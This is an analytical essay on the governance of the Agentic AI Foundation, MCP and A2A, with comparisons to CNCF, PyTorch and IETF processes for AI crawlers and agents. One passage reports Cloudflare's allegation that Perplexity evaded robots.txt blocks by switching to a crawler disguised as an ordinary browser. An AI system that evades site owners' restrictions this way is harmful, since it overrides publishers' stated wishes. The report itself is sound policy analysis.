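The technical committee consists of one representative from each platinum member. It sets the requirements for projects that want to join and reviews their applications. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the committee meets every two weeks, records its meetings and lets anyone watch. Outsiders can therefore see how the committee treats an application but cannot vote on it.

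Companies in the lower tiers have more opportunities in the working groups, which draft proposals for the board and the committee on subjects such as security, agentic commerce and regulation. When the foundation set up the first seven groups, it said platinum members chaired all of them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* page also lists chairs from Cisco and Shopify, both gold members. A bank worried about agents that act without approval could write a detailed proposal in one of these groups. If the board took up the proposal, the bank would share one of the nine votes with about 49 other companies. Even if the board approved it, MCP's maintainers would still decide the protocol's wording.

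### The three-year vetoes

During the foundation's three-year start-up period, any platinum member that has contributed a project can also veto charter amendments, new rules or policies, an increase in the platinum cap and the admission of further projects, according to Bucknall and colleagues' description of the charter. They name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power. If the period began with the launch, it will end in December 2028.

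If the gold members decided that one seat was too few for 50 companies and asked for a second, the charter would have to be amended. Block could stop the amendment by itself, even if every other board member supported it. A veto can only prevent changes, but a company that already has a guaranteed seat and a cap on its rivals may not want many.

The power over admissions could affect the protocols more. If developers built a competitor to MCP and asked the foundation to host it, Anthropic could veto the application. The developers could still publish their protocol, but without the foundation's funding, events and reputation for neutrality.

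The vetoes have not kept the foundation small so far. In October it admitted four more projects (Deutscher, *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*, 2026), which brought the total to ten, up from three at launch (EconoTimes, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives*, 2026). A2A joined in August, although any of the three companies could have vetoed it. This is some evidence that the companies don't routinely use their vetoes to exclude competitors' work, but it doesn't show how they would treat a direct replacement for one of their own projects.

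It is less clear whether A2A gave Google a veto of its own. Google is a platinum member and created the protocol, but it gave A2A to the Linux Foundation six months before the AAIF existed. Read literally, the charter's condition for a veto is that a company has contributed a project to the AAIF. A2A's transfer to the AAIF in August 2026 was a move within the Linux Foundation, so on that reading Google has no veto.

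"Contributor" could also mean the company that originally gave the project away, even if the project went somewhere else first. Bucknall and colleagues wrote after A2A's move and still name only three companies with a veto, which supports the literal reading, but they don't discuss Google's case. Google therefore probably has no veto and has to rely on its vote. If it does have a veto, half of the platinum members can each block a change to the charter.

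### The eight people who decide what MCP requires

Companies have no formal seats within MCP itself. The project has two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and six core maintainers: Peter Alexander, Caitie McCaffrey, Kurtis Van Gent, Clare Liguori, Paul Carleton and Nick Cooper. Below them, a larger group maintains particular parts of the project, such as an SDK or the documentation. Contributors report problems and suggest changes.

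Each level can overrule the one below. Core maintainers can reverse a maintainer's decision by majority vote, and they appoint and remove maintainers. A lead maintainer can veto any decision by either group, and the leads appoint and remove the core maintainers. If all six core maintainers voted to replace the SHOULD in the refusal rule with a MUST, a lead could still veto the change, and the governance rules give the core maintainers no way to override the veto.

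All of these positions belong to individuals. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules reserve no seats for companies, and a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role. Cooper works for OpenAI, represents it on the foundation's board and is also a core maintainer of MCP. If he left OpenAI, the company could send someone else to the board, but it could not give his maintainer role to a colleague.

The rule gives maintainers some independence. But all of MCP's leaders work for platinum members, so in practice MCP is more like an industry consortium than the rule makes it look. A maintainer who votes against their employer's interests keeps their position in MCP but may have to explain the vote at work.

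### Changing the rules of MCP

Suppose a consumer organisation wants MCP to reserve one core maintainer's position for a representative of ordinary users. Only lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, so the organisation would first have to persuade Soria Parra or Delimarsky. The lead would then publish the exact wording and the reasons for it, and allow at least five days for comments. Two-thirds of all core maintainers would then have to approve the change in a recorded vote, and LF Projects would have to approve it after them.

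The lead maintainers count as core maintainers, so eight people can vote. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of all core maintainers, not just of those who vote, so it takes six votes to pass, and three people can block it by voting no or not voting. If the leads did not count, an amendment would need four votes out of six, and three people could still block it.

A single company could therefore block an amendment if it employed three of the eight. The governance page doesn't list employers, but the Agentic AI Foundation's records show that its technical committee has a chair from Anthropic and a co-chair from Microsoft. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the chair is one of MCP's lead maintainers and the co-chair is a core maintainer. Together with Cooper of OpenAI, they account for three of the eight. Any of these three companies could block an amendment if it also employed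 two of the other five.

The right to propose amendments may matter more than the vote, because an amendment the two leads don't want never reaches a vote, whatever the other six think. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that only two people can make any decision to increase accountability or representation. This is nearly right. The leads cannot adopt such a change by themselves, since they need four more votes and the consent of LF Projects. But they also choose the core maintainers, so if they lacked the votes, they could in principle replace some of the people voting.

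The consent of LF Projects is the only outside check in this procedure. It could stop the leads from giving themselves the right to sell the MCP name, for example. It would not help the consumer organisation, because LF Projects can approve or refuse an amendment but cannot propose one.

### How a proposal becomes a rule

Anyone can propose a change to the specification by writing a SEP, and Delimarsky's rule on installing local servers began as one. The process for changing who decides on the specification is much less open.

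Under the current procedure, such a proposal goes to the core maintainers once it has a sponsor. They meet every two weeks to discuss proposals and vote on them, and can settle smaller ones on Discord, a chat service. The leads can veto the result. Delimarsky's rule is now final, but the people who click on installation links had no vote on it at any stage, either directly or through an elected representative.

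The Model Context Protocol project requires its maintainers to record all decisions and the discussion behind them, and to make the records available on Discord. Notes on proposals should also be public. An outsider who disagrees with a new rule can therefore often find out who supported it and why. Many regulators publish less about their internal arguments. However, the project may also keep some channels private, and the handling of OX Security's report shows that an important decision can be made entirely outside the SEP procedure.

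The procedure also favours people whom the maintainers already know. Delimarsky is now one of the two lead maintainers. Even Sam Morrow of GitHub had trouble finding a sponsor for his proposal on more precise tool labels. A patients' group or a trade union could submit a proposal on the same terms, but it would need to write it as a technical specification and find a maintainer willing to take responsibility for it.

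### A2A's steering committee

A2A divides power among companies more evenly. Its steering committee consists of AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. The AAIF leaves technical decisions to its projects, so its board did not gain control of the A2A specification when A2A moved into the foundation in August 2026.

Only AWS, Google and Microsoft have both a seat on this committee and a platinum seat in the foundation. Cisco, IBM and Salesforce also sit on the committee and help decide what A2A requires, but as gold members they share a single representative on the foundation's board with dozens of other companies. Anthropic and OpenAI can veto changes to the foundation's charter but have no seat on the A2A committee, which decides what an A2A agent may keep hidden.

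Google cannot easily turn A2A to its own advantage, because eight companies sit on the committee and SAP or Microsoft would notice and object. They have less reason to object to the principle of opacity, which benefits all eight companies. The travellers whose flights these agents book have no representative on the committee or the board.

### Neutral towards companies

The Agentic AI Foundation defends this structure mainly on the grounds of neutrality. It argues that many open-source projects are formally open but controlled in practice by one organisation, which is acceptable for a product but "a liability for infrastructure". Developers hesitate to build on a standard that its owner might change to suit its own plans. Block (2025) described the new foundation as a place "where no single company dominates".

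The claim holds for ordinary votes on the board, where no company has more than one vote in nine. The donation also put an organisation that doesn't sell AI models in charge of MCP's legal affairs. The licence would prevent Anthropic from stopping OpenAI from using MCP. A competitor deciding in 2024 whether to build on Anthropic's protocol did not have all of these protections.

The claim is weaker for MCP's technical decisions. At least one of the two people who can veto any change to the specification works for Anthropic, and the donation did not reduce that person's powers. The foundation's own standard is effective control, and a change of legal owner does not settle who has it.

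Neutrality also protects users less than it protects companies. The platinum members compete with each other, so if Anthropic proposed a message format that worked well only with Claude, OpenAI and Google would have good reason to object, which would also protect users. On the refusal rule, the members' interests may largely coincide, since each of them sells or uses agents that seem more capable when they don't stop to ask. If a weak rule suits all of them, their rivalry does little to protect users from it.

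Some members have reasons to want stricter rules. Bloomberg is mainly a customer for AI models, and gold members such as JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Wells Fargo have to answer to regulators and to customers who lose money. These members could help the public get stricter rules on approvals and audit records. But the banks have only a share of one board seat, and they would want rules that protect banks. A bank that requires agents to get approval before making payments may not care whether they reveal a customer's contacts.

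### Overlapping posts and missing safeguards

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most detailed criticism of this structure. They argue that many small choices, each harmless enough alone, together concentrate authority in a few technology companies and their employees. They cite the platinum cap, the vetoes, and three people who hold posts in both the foundation and MCP. The chair and co-chair of the technical committee are both among MCP's eight decision-makers, and Cooper sits on both the technical committee and the board.

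Some overlap is reasonable, because the committee has to judge whether a new project would work with MCP, which takes people who know MCP well, and a small field has few experts. But if the developers of a competitor to MCP applied, their application would go to a committee whose chair and co-chair both help to run the protocol they want to replace. If the committee approved it, Anthropic could use its veto.

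A conflict-of-interest policy could require the chair to step aside in such a case, or at least to declare the connection, but Bucknall and colleagues found none at the AAIF. The AAIF's charter also has no statement of values like that of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, which rejects "pay-to-play" decision-making. The board could adopt a conflict-of-interest policy at any time, but during the start-up period any of the three founding companies could veto it as a new policy.

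Bucknall and colleagues allege no abuse of these powers, but they worry that the community could do little if the lead maintainers favoured their employers' products. Such abuse would also be hard to recognise, because a maintainer who rejects a proposal that would hurt an employer can usually find a technical objection, which may even be sound. The requirement that leads explain their decisions publicly lets other engineers judge the explanations but gives them no power to act on their judgment.

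Nobody outside MCP's leadership can remove a lead maintainer, whereas the IETF lets its active participants petition to recall a leader. The best defence of MCP's arrangement is that a protocol growing this fast needs a coherent design, and that two people with lasting authority can provide it. A larger, elected group might have spent months arguing over the July 2026 revision, or accepted every member's favourite feature to get it approved.

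That defence would be stronger if the arrangement had an end date. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the foundation's start-up period is the only part of the structure with a time limit, so the lead maintainers' powers will not lapse when MCP's growth slows. Coherence also doesn't require leaders whom nobody can remove. PyTorch, a Linux Foundation project, also gives a lead maintainer final authority, but a supermajority of its core maintainers can remove that person. MCP could adopt the same rule without giving up its leads' control over the design, but one of the two leads would have to propose it.

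## What happened when earlier projects moved to the Linux Foundation

Google and Meta each gave an important project to the Linux Foundation before Anthropic did, long enough ago for researchers to study what followed. Kubernetes, which runs and manages applications across many computers, began at Google and became open source in July 2014. According to *The Kubernetes Security Landscape* (2024), Google and the Linux Foundation formed the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) in 2015, with Kubernetes as its first project. Meta created PyTorch, a library for building and training neural networks, and moved it to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation in September 2022.

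Companies have commercial reasons for donating software. *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) examines these reasons across 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation. According to *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025), Meta's stated aim was to attract code and money from other organisations.

### Seats, elections and removal

The table compares the rules of the three foundations and of one project in each. Most of the entries come from Bucknall and colleagues.

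| | AAIF and MCP | CNCF and Kubernetes | PyTorch Foundation and PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on platinum members | 8 | None | None |
| Board seats for platinum members | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Board seats for gold members | 1 in total | 1 per 5 members, up to 3 | 1 per 3 members |
| Board seats for silver members | None | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 |
| Other board seats | None | 2 for elected project committers, 1 each for the chairs of the technical committee and the end-user board | 1 for associate members, 1 for the technical council |
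| Technical committee | 1 seat per platinum member | 11 seats: the board elects 6, end users 2, project maintainers 1 and the committee itself 2 | 1 seat per platinum member, 1 per 3 gold members, 1 per participating project |
| Who leads the project | 2 lead maintainers, for life | 7-member steering committee | 1 lead maintainer |
| How others can replace the leaders | They cannot | Active contributors hold elections for two-year terms | A supermajority of core maintainers can remove the lead |

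If the AAIF used CNCF's formula, its 50 or so gold members would have three board seats, its silver members would have three more, and four would go to the technical community and end users. The eight platinum companies would have eight votes out of 18 instead of eight out of nine, so they would need other members' votes to pass anything. Under the PyTorch Foundation's formula, the gold members alone would have 16 seats. CNCF itself does not cap the number of platinum members, so they hold a majority on its board whenever there are more than ten of them.

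These seats have limited influence on the software. CNCF's board makes almost no technical decisions, and its charter lets existing projects keep their own technical governance. Kubernetes contributors can vote out their project's leaders because it has its own elected steering committee. Joining a foundation doesn't automatically give a project such a committee. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025) describes how the Debian operating system and the Python programming language replaced rule by their founders with elections, while Linux is still led by its founder.

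PyTorch also kept a single leader. PyTorch (2019), a list of maintainers last updated in April 2026, names Soumith Chintala as the lead. He started the project while working at what is now Meta. Under PyTorch's rules, the core maintainers can remove the lead, but the lead is responsible for evaluating nominations of new core maintainers. The lead could therefore influence who votes on a removal.

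### CNCF's neutrality clause and end users

CNCF (2015), the foundation's charter, lists neutrality among several principles that CNCF "will strive to adhere to". The charter sets no penalty for violating neutrality, and it gives companies that pay more a larger say on the board. Under a more precise provision, if more than two members of the technical committee work for the same group of companies, they must agree on who steps down or draw lots. A similar limit on MCP's eight decision-makers would prevent any one company from employing the three people needed to block a change to MCP's governance.

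CNCF added some of its present seats after it was founded. Four years after the foundation's creation, CNCF (2019) announced the technical committee's first seat for project maintainers and a second seat for end users. The end-user board was new in December 2023, according to the minutes in CNCF (2024), and in June 2025 the governing board discussed further charter amendments for a programme for contributing end users (CNCF, 2025). The AAIF is only a year old and could add seats in the same way. But while CNCF can amend its charter with the approval of two-thirds of its board, any one of the AAIF's founding companies can veto an amendment until the foundation's start-up period ends.

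An "end user" here is an organisation that runs this kind of software internally and does not sell products based on CNCF projects. A supermarket chain that runs its online shop on Kubernetes could qualify, but its shoppers could not. The end-user board is also advisory, and under the charter its recommendations may never direct a project to do anything. If the AAIF copied this arrangement, a bank that uses agents would gain a way to raise its concerns, but its customers would still depend on the bank to raise theirs.

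### Who wrote PyTorch before and after the transfer

*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) covers PyTorch up to the day Meta announced the transfer. The researchers used email addresses and online profiles to identify contributors' employers, and found that Meta's employees had made 84% of commits (recorded changes to the code). They also interviewed ten developers from other companies who had worked on PyTorch or two similar projects. One described regular closed-door meetings in which PyTorch's maintainers and selected companies exchanged release plans. The researchers conclude that control by one company created an imbalance of power, including the risk that the company would change the software's licence.

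Yue and Nagle studied what happened next, using data on 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023, a year after the announcement. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because Meta had already told some companies about the plan. To separate the effect of the transfer from general trends, they compared changes in activity among company employees with changes among contributors with no known company over the same period.

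Their regression estimates imply the following chances that a contributor would make at least one commit in a given month:

| Contributor's employer | Before April 2022 | April to September 2022 | From October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Other companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Chip makers among them | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| The remaining companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
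| No known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Yue and Nagle report a 25.7% increase for outside companies, but they divide the change by the later figure. Dividing by the starting figure gives about 35%. Their method puts the increase for chip makers at 47.1%, even though these companies' estimated likelihood of contributing roughly doubled. The result for chip makers is statistically significant, but the result for all outside companies after the transfer is not and could be due to chance.

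The paper attributes the chip makers' response to what economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose a chip maker spends a year adapting PyTorch to its processors. If Meta controls the project, it can later drop support for those processors, and the chip maker loses its investment. A company that only uses PyTorch in an app has less to fear, because it relies on features that everyone else also needs. On this account, the transfer reassured the companies that had the most to lose.

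The surge of interest in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 could also explain the change. To test this, Yue and Nagle looked at TensorFlow, a similar library that Google still controlled. Chip makers did not increase their work on TensorFlow relative to other companies, which supports Yue and Nagle's explanation. They also found no general rise among companies that joined PyTorch's first board. Nagle's research group receives funding from the Linux Foundation, which Yue and Nagle say had no role in the analysis.

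Meta's activity rose before the announcement and then fell back, so the project gained little overall. The fall looks larger or smaller depending on the starting date, because Meta's participation had been growing for some time. Nagle (2024), the abstract of an earlier version, calls the decrease in Meta's contributions "significant", while the April 2025 draft calls it "small".

Neither study shows how Meta's share of all commits changed. The difference between the 84% in Osborne and colleagues' study and the 71% that Yue and Nagle report can't be read as a decline, because the 71% covers PyTorch's whole history, including the years before the transfer. Yue and Nagle also include dozens of related repositories and use a different method to identify employers.

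### What Meta still controlled

Companies that contribute code to a project do not necessarily decide what goes into it. Meta (2022) announced that the transfer would not change PyTorch's separate technical governance, and PyTorch wrote of its newly codified rules that "this doesn't change how we run things". Yue and Nagle note that in July 2024, almost two years later, only Meta employees could carry out the final step of adding a change to the code. An engineer at Intel could write a change and get it approved, but could not add it. Meta's internal systems used the latest version of PyTorch directly, so the public copy on GitHub was technically a mirror of one inside the company.

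Yue and Nagle interpret the transfer as a shift of control, arguing that Meta could no longer set PyTorch's direction alone. But the board handled business matters and the technical process stayed the same, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. The transfer may have mattered more because it changed what other companies expected Meta to do. After publicly promising neutrality, Meta would have been embarrassed to drop support for a rival's chips, even if its employees were still technically able to. The rise in chip makers' contributions is consistent with either explanation.

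### Corporate dominance inside foundations

Other projects have also stayed dependent on one company after joining a foundation. Osborne and colleagues cite earlier research showing that IBM still dominated the Eclipse programming tools long after it set up a foundation for them. In OpenStack, a foundation project for running cloud services, 10% of the companies made 80% of the commits.

Similar evidence comes from CNCF's early years. App Developer Magazine's *Even without Kubernetes Google dominates code commits across CNCF* reports a count by the software company Mirantis in which Google led contributions across the foundation. Other companies often dominated individual projects. Uber made 64% of the commits to Jaeger, and Buoyant made 84% of those to Linkerd, a tool for managing traffic between programs. In all but one CNCF project, at least one company made 40% or more of the commits.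 The count is too old to describe CNCF today, and it doesn't show whether these companies had been more dominant before their projects joined.

Linkerd is a later example of why such dominance can matter. In February 2024 its stable releases moved into Buoyant's commercial distribution, according to *Why Memory Components Fail* (2026), a study of software for storing and handling data. Linkerd remained a CNCF project, and its source code kept its open licence, so anyone could still build the software. But users who wanted a tested, stable version had to get it from Buoyant.

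Foundations do seem to protect projects from some changes. The same study found harmful licensing or sustainability events in 23 of 61 projects controlled by one company (38%), but in only two of 43 under foundations (5%). In April 2025 Synadia tried to withdraw its messaging software, NATS, from CNCF, but the foundation's charter prevented it. The difference between 38% and 5% probably overstates what foundations achieve, because a company that expects to restrict its software later has good reason not to donate it.

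### How far the comparison extends to MCP and A2A

PyTorch's transfer suggests that the AAIF's neutrality could encourage companies whose products depend closely on MCP to invest in it. A company that sells security software for MCP servers, for example, has something to lose if Anthropic changes the protocol to suit Claude. But PyTorch's transfer brought no comparable increase from companies that only used the software, and the data don't cover the people who used those companies' apps.

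A protocol is also harder to leave than a piece of software. A company unhappy with PyTorch can copy the code and run its own version, but a company that made its own version of MCP's message format would lose the benefit of sharing a format with many others. Bucknall and colleagues think competing directly with MCP is probably infeasible at its current scale, partly because many companies that might back a rival already support MCP through the AAIF. The people who control the specification therefore have less reason to fear that dissatisfied contributors will leave.

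Conduct rules are a partial exception. MCP's licence would let a consumer organisation publish a version of the protocol in which hosts MUST let people refuse tool calls, and hosts that followed it would still work with every existing server. The hard part would be persuading host makers to adopt it, and no foundation's voting rules would help with that.

Contribution counts are an even worse measure of power over a specification than of power over software. CNCF (2026) says its statistics count reviews, comments, commits, reported issues and proposed changes. Changing SHOULD to MUST in the refusal rule might therefore count as one commit, the same as correcting a spelling mistake, and blocking that change might count as one comment. Companies other than Anthropic could come to write most of MCP's text while MCP's two lead maintainers kept their veto over all of it.

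Neither Kubernetes nor PyTorch had to decide when an agent should ask a person for permission, so their histories can't show whether elections or more board seats would produce better rules on this. Kubernetes' voters are active contributors, and an MCP election on the same terms would give the vote mainly to developers, many of whom may prefer fewer permission requests. MCP's own records of proposals and votes could provide more direct evidence, especially if they show a maintainer supporting a stricter conduct rule that would make their employer's product less convenient.

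## How the IETF makes rules for AI crawlers and agents

The IETF has developed internet standards since 1986, and it now applies the same procedure to questions about how AI systems should behave on the web. It has no members, so companies cannot buy a seat, and governments have no formal role. Anyone can join a working group, as Bucknall and colleagues explain, and everyone takes part as an individual, although employers pay many participants to do so.

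### From an idea to a standard

A new subject usually starts with an open session where participants discuss whether the problem is worth solving. Supporters then draft a charter that defines what a working group would do. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves charters and standards, votes on the draft, and a single member can hold it up until the others resolve the objection.

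On 31 August 2026, Roman Danyliw of the IESG blocked the draft charter of a group working on how agents find each other, according to the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026). Danyliw asked what the draft ruled out, since it allowed discovery within local networks, within organisations and between organisations, which together cover almost everything. The charter that the IETF approved in October allows discovery between organisations only if they are cooperating and have a trust relationship.

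Once a group exists, it works on public drafts and decides by rough consensus rather than by vote. The chairs may ask people in a meeting to hum for one option and then another, or to raise their hands in an online tool, but only to gauge opinion. They must then make sure the group deals with the objections. In RFC 7282, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), Pete Resnick explains that a group must address every issue but need not accommodate it.

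Suppose a group is about to recommend that agents show a confirmation box before they spend money, and one participant objects that blind users may be unable to use it. Replying that most people like the draft does not answer her objection. The group can answer it by requiring the box to work with screen readers, or by showing that another provision already solves the problem, even if she still disagrees. According to Resnick, five people with an unanswered objection can stop a proposal that a hundred support. Once the group has answered an objection, the proposal can go ahead with only five supporters, even if a hundred people keep repeating the objection.

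The chairs judge when a group has reached this point, which gives them a good deal of power. Anyone who thinks the chairs judged wrongly can appeal to the IESG member responsible for the group, then to the whole IESG, and then to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which sets long-term technical direction.

A committee drawn by lot chooses the members of both bodies. Its ten voting members serve for a year, and one way to qualify for the draw is to have attended three of the past five IETF meetings. The organisers announce in advance which public numbers, such as lottery results, will determine the draw, so anyone can repeat the calculation. No more than two of the ten may have the same main employer. Without this limit, a company that employed 60 of 200 volunteers would get three places on average.

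Most leaders serve two-year terms. Twenty people who qualify for the draw can petition to remove a leader early. A second committee, drawn in the same way, can then dismiss the leader by a three-quarters majority. MCP's lead maintainers, by contrast, hold their positions for life.

### The robots.txt file

The oldest widely used conduct rule for automated visitors to websites is a text file called robots.txt. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and search engines followed it as a de facto standard for 28 years. The IETF published it as RFC 9309 in September 2022, with Koster and three Google employees as authors.

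A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in the training data for OpenAI's models can add two lines to its robots.txt file, one naming OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and one closing the whole site to it. A crawler is a program that collects web pages automatically. Before fetching an article, the crawler should download the file and look for rules under its own name, or for the general rules if there are none. If several rules apply to the article's address, the most specific one wins. If a server error prevents the crawler from reading the file, it must assume that the whole site is closed.

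RFC 9309 says that robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization", and a crawler that ignores them can usually still fetch the article. Like MCP's rule on refusing tool calls, robots.txt depends on developers choosing to follow it.

The file also predates the questions publishers now ask. It controls whether a crawler may fetch a page but not what the crawler's owner does with the page, so it doesn't help much when one company collects a page once and uses it for both search and AI. It identifies crawlers by the names they give, which anyone can change. It was also unclear from the start whether a program that fetches one page at a user's request counts as a crawler. Google's documentation says that the company's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt because a person asked for the page.

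### How far AI crawlers obey it

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim and colleagues at Duke University changed the robots.txt files on the university's websites and tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers were among the kinds that rarely checked the file. A university's sites may attract an unusual mix of visitors, and bots that hide their identity probably behave worse.

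TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits if publishers believe robots.txt has failed. Its figure also depends on counting fetches triggered by users as violations, which Google and others would dispute.

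In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of evading robots.txt. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had listed, closed them to all crawlers and then asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity's answers contained details from the sites. According to Cloudflare, when websites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, Perplexity used another that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT stopped crawling under the same rules. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's and that an assistant acting for a user is not a crawler.

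These findings are more than a year old, and crawlers change quickly. They fit a pattern in which companies obey robots.txt when they lose little by doing so. A search engine that obeyed it in 2005 lost a few pages, and the websites it did visit wanted the traffic. An AI company that obeys it today may lose material that its competitors are using.

### AI Preferences

The IETF's AI Preferences working group is trying to give publishers a way to state preferences about how their content is used, as well as about access to it. Its charter, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *IETF AI Preferences Working Group*, covers preferences about how AI developers collect and process content. The group is writing two documents. One defines a vocabulary for these preferences and is edited by Paul Keller of Open Future, a digital policy organisation, and Martin Thomson of the browser maker Mozilla. The other, by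 Thomson and Gary Illyes of Google, explains how to attach the terms to a web page, according to Potaroo's *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*. A publisher could put the terms in robots.txt or send them with the page.

The vocabulary has caused most of the disagreement. A newspaper may be happy for a search engine to list an article but not for an AI system to summarise it so well that nobody visits its site. The search engine's owner may regard the summary as part of search. Whoever defines "search" therefore decides whether the newspaper can refuse summaries and still be listed, and that choice could be worth a lot of money.

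The group tried to close the discussion with a last call, the final request for objections, but didn't reach consensus. According to notes from the IETF, the chairs then turned to a "Minimum Viable Product", removing disputed terms to get a core that people could accept. Mark Nottingham, one of the chairs, told an IETF meeting in March 2026 that the group had taken out many of the contentious terms. He added that it made progress at its special meetings but little between them (IETF 2026, minutes).

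Both documents had a target date of August 2026. The draft on attaching preferences had expired by July, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* listing. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the vocabulary draft published in August, carries a notice that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS". It was still unfinished in October, when *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) described the group's work. The cuts may still lead to a standard, but they could also remove the distinctions that publishers most wanted.

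Even a finished standard would only let publishers state their preferences. Flanagan notes that the group does not try to identify crawlers, enforce those preferences or check whether AI systems respected them. The standard would most likely matter in disputes outside the IETF, where a company that ignored a clear, standard statement would find it harder to tell a court or a customer that it hadn't understood the publisher's wishes.

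### Web Bot Auth

The Web Bot Auth group works on identifying bots. The main proposal, a 2026 draft on the group's mailing list, would have bots sign their requests, much as a company can sign its A2A Agent Card. The company that runs a crawler would publish its public key at a fixed web address and include a header with the key's location in each request. A bot that copied the crawler's name still could not produce its signature.

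This would make robots.txt more useful to the newspaper. The newspaper could admit a search crawler it recognises and turn away any visitor that falsely uses that crawler's name. If a signed crawler ignored the newspaper's rules, the newspaper would know whom to block or sue.

The main dispute is whether a website needs to know who is visiting. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a site recognise wanted traffic and limit the number of requests without linking any request to a particular sender. Eric Rescorla works independently and Richard Barnes works for Cisco.

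If websites come to expect signatures from known companies, they will still admit Google's crawler but may block a new search engine, a university researcher or a volunteer archive. A personal agent that signs everything it fetches could also create a record of what its user reads. Anonymous credentials reduce these risks, but a publisher can't use them to find out which company copied its archive.

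As of the IETF's December 2025 listing, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group had not adopted any draft. In April 2026 the group was still discussing its purpose. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) collected possible uses to inform a debate about the group's "scope and intent". The signing proposal and the anonymous alternative both remained individual drafts in 2026. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and such drafts have no official standing.

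### Whether the IETF has taken up agent protocols

The IETF has begun work on parts of agent communication, but it is not writing a replacement for MCP or A2A. In January 2026 Dave Raggett of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, described a more ambitious plan. A new IETF group would have produced a framework and separate protocols for long-running sessions and collaboration between agents, probably building on A2A. In March participants held a session to coordinate the many overlapping efforts. The IETF request for the session included a promise not to choose between them.

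By July, when supporters met in Vienna to form a group called agentproto, the IETF slides described its scope as the framework and the session protocol. The session protocol would work underneath MCP and A2A. In one example, a business traveller tells an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight, and the cancellation has to pass through several other agents to reach the right company's agent.

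The chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions, including these six from the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026):

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
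| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Support for forming a group was much stronger than support for the one proposed. The results were not binding, and the chairs took the disagreement about scope back to the mailing list, where people who had not been in Vienna could object. The last two rows may be a worse sign, because a protocol that many people draft but few build could end up like OSI.

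Several speakers doubted that developers would switch. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their software on an IETF layer when they already managed sessions and context at scale. Maxwell Gerber asked how a session layer would fit with MCP, which was about to remove sessions. A participant from MCP had proposed changes to the draft charter, which was some sign of cooperation.

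The plan left out most questions of conduct. The charter excluded "AI agent behavioral security", and Altanai Bisht objected that the protocol should at least produce signals that help applications detect misuse. Naveed Ihsanullah asked who would record an agent's lasting owner, pointing out that credentials expire and sessions end, and that an audit is useful only if it can identify who was responsible.

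In July, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page listed the group as not yet chartered. The October charter on agent discovery names agentproto as an example of a working group to coordinate with, which suggests the IETF had approved it by then or expected to.

The discovery group is active and will define the minimum public information about an agent, such as its type, address and protocol, which overlaps with part of A2A's Agent Card. Its charter leaves out identity and ways to judge whether an agent deserves trust. Other groups deal with identity and permission. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) found so many proposals for these that two independent ones had the same name, AAuth. One is now an input to work at another body, the OpenID Foundation.

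In November, participants at an IETF meeting in San Francisco discussed forming a group on auditing. The agenda included a use case for end users and the difference between logging and auditing. A2A recommends audit trails without defining them. An audit standard could one day fill that gap, but it is still far off, since this was only a first discussion.

### The case for the IETF

If MCP were an IETF protocol, a disability group that objected to its approval rule could join the working group without an invitation. The chairs would have to make sure somebody answered the objection, and the disability group could appeal if they didn't. In MCP, the disability group would need a maintainer to sponsor its proposal, and its last appeal would be to the project's leaders.

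They could also cite RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*, which Nottingham wrote and the IAB published in 2020. It says the IETF should favour end users, the people whose activities its standards support, when their interests conflict with those of other parties. Neither MCP nor A2A has a comparable principle. Applied to the refusal rule, the RFC's principle would put the interests of a person whose savings an agent can access before those of a developer who wants the agent to run without stopping.

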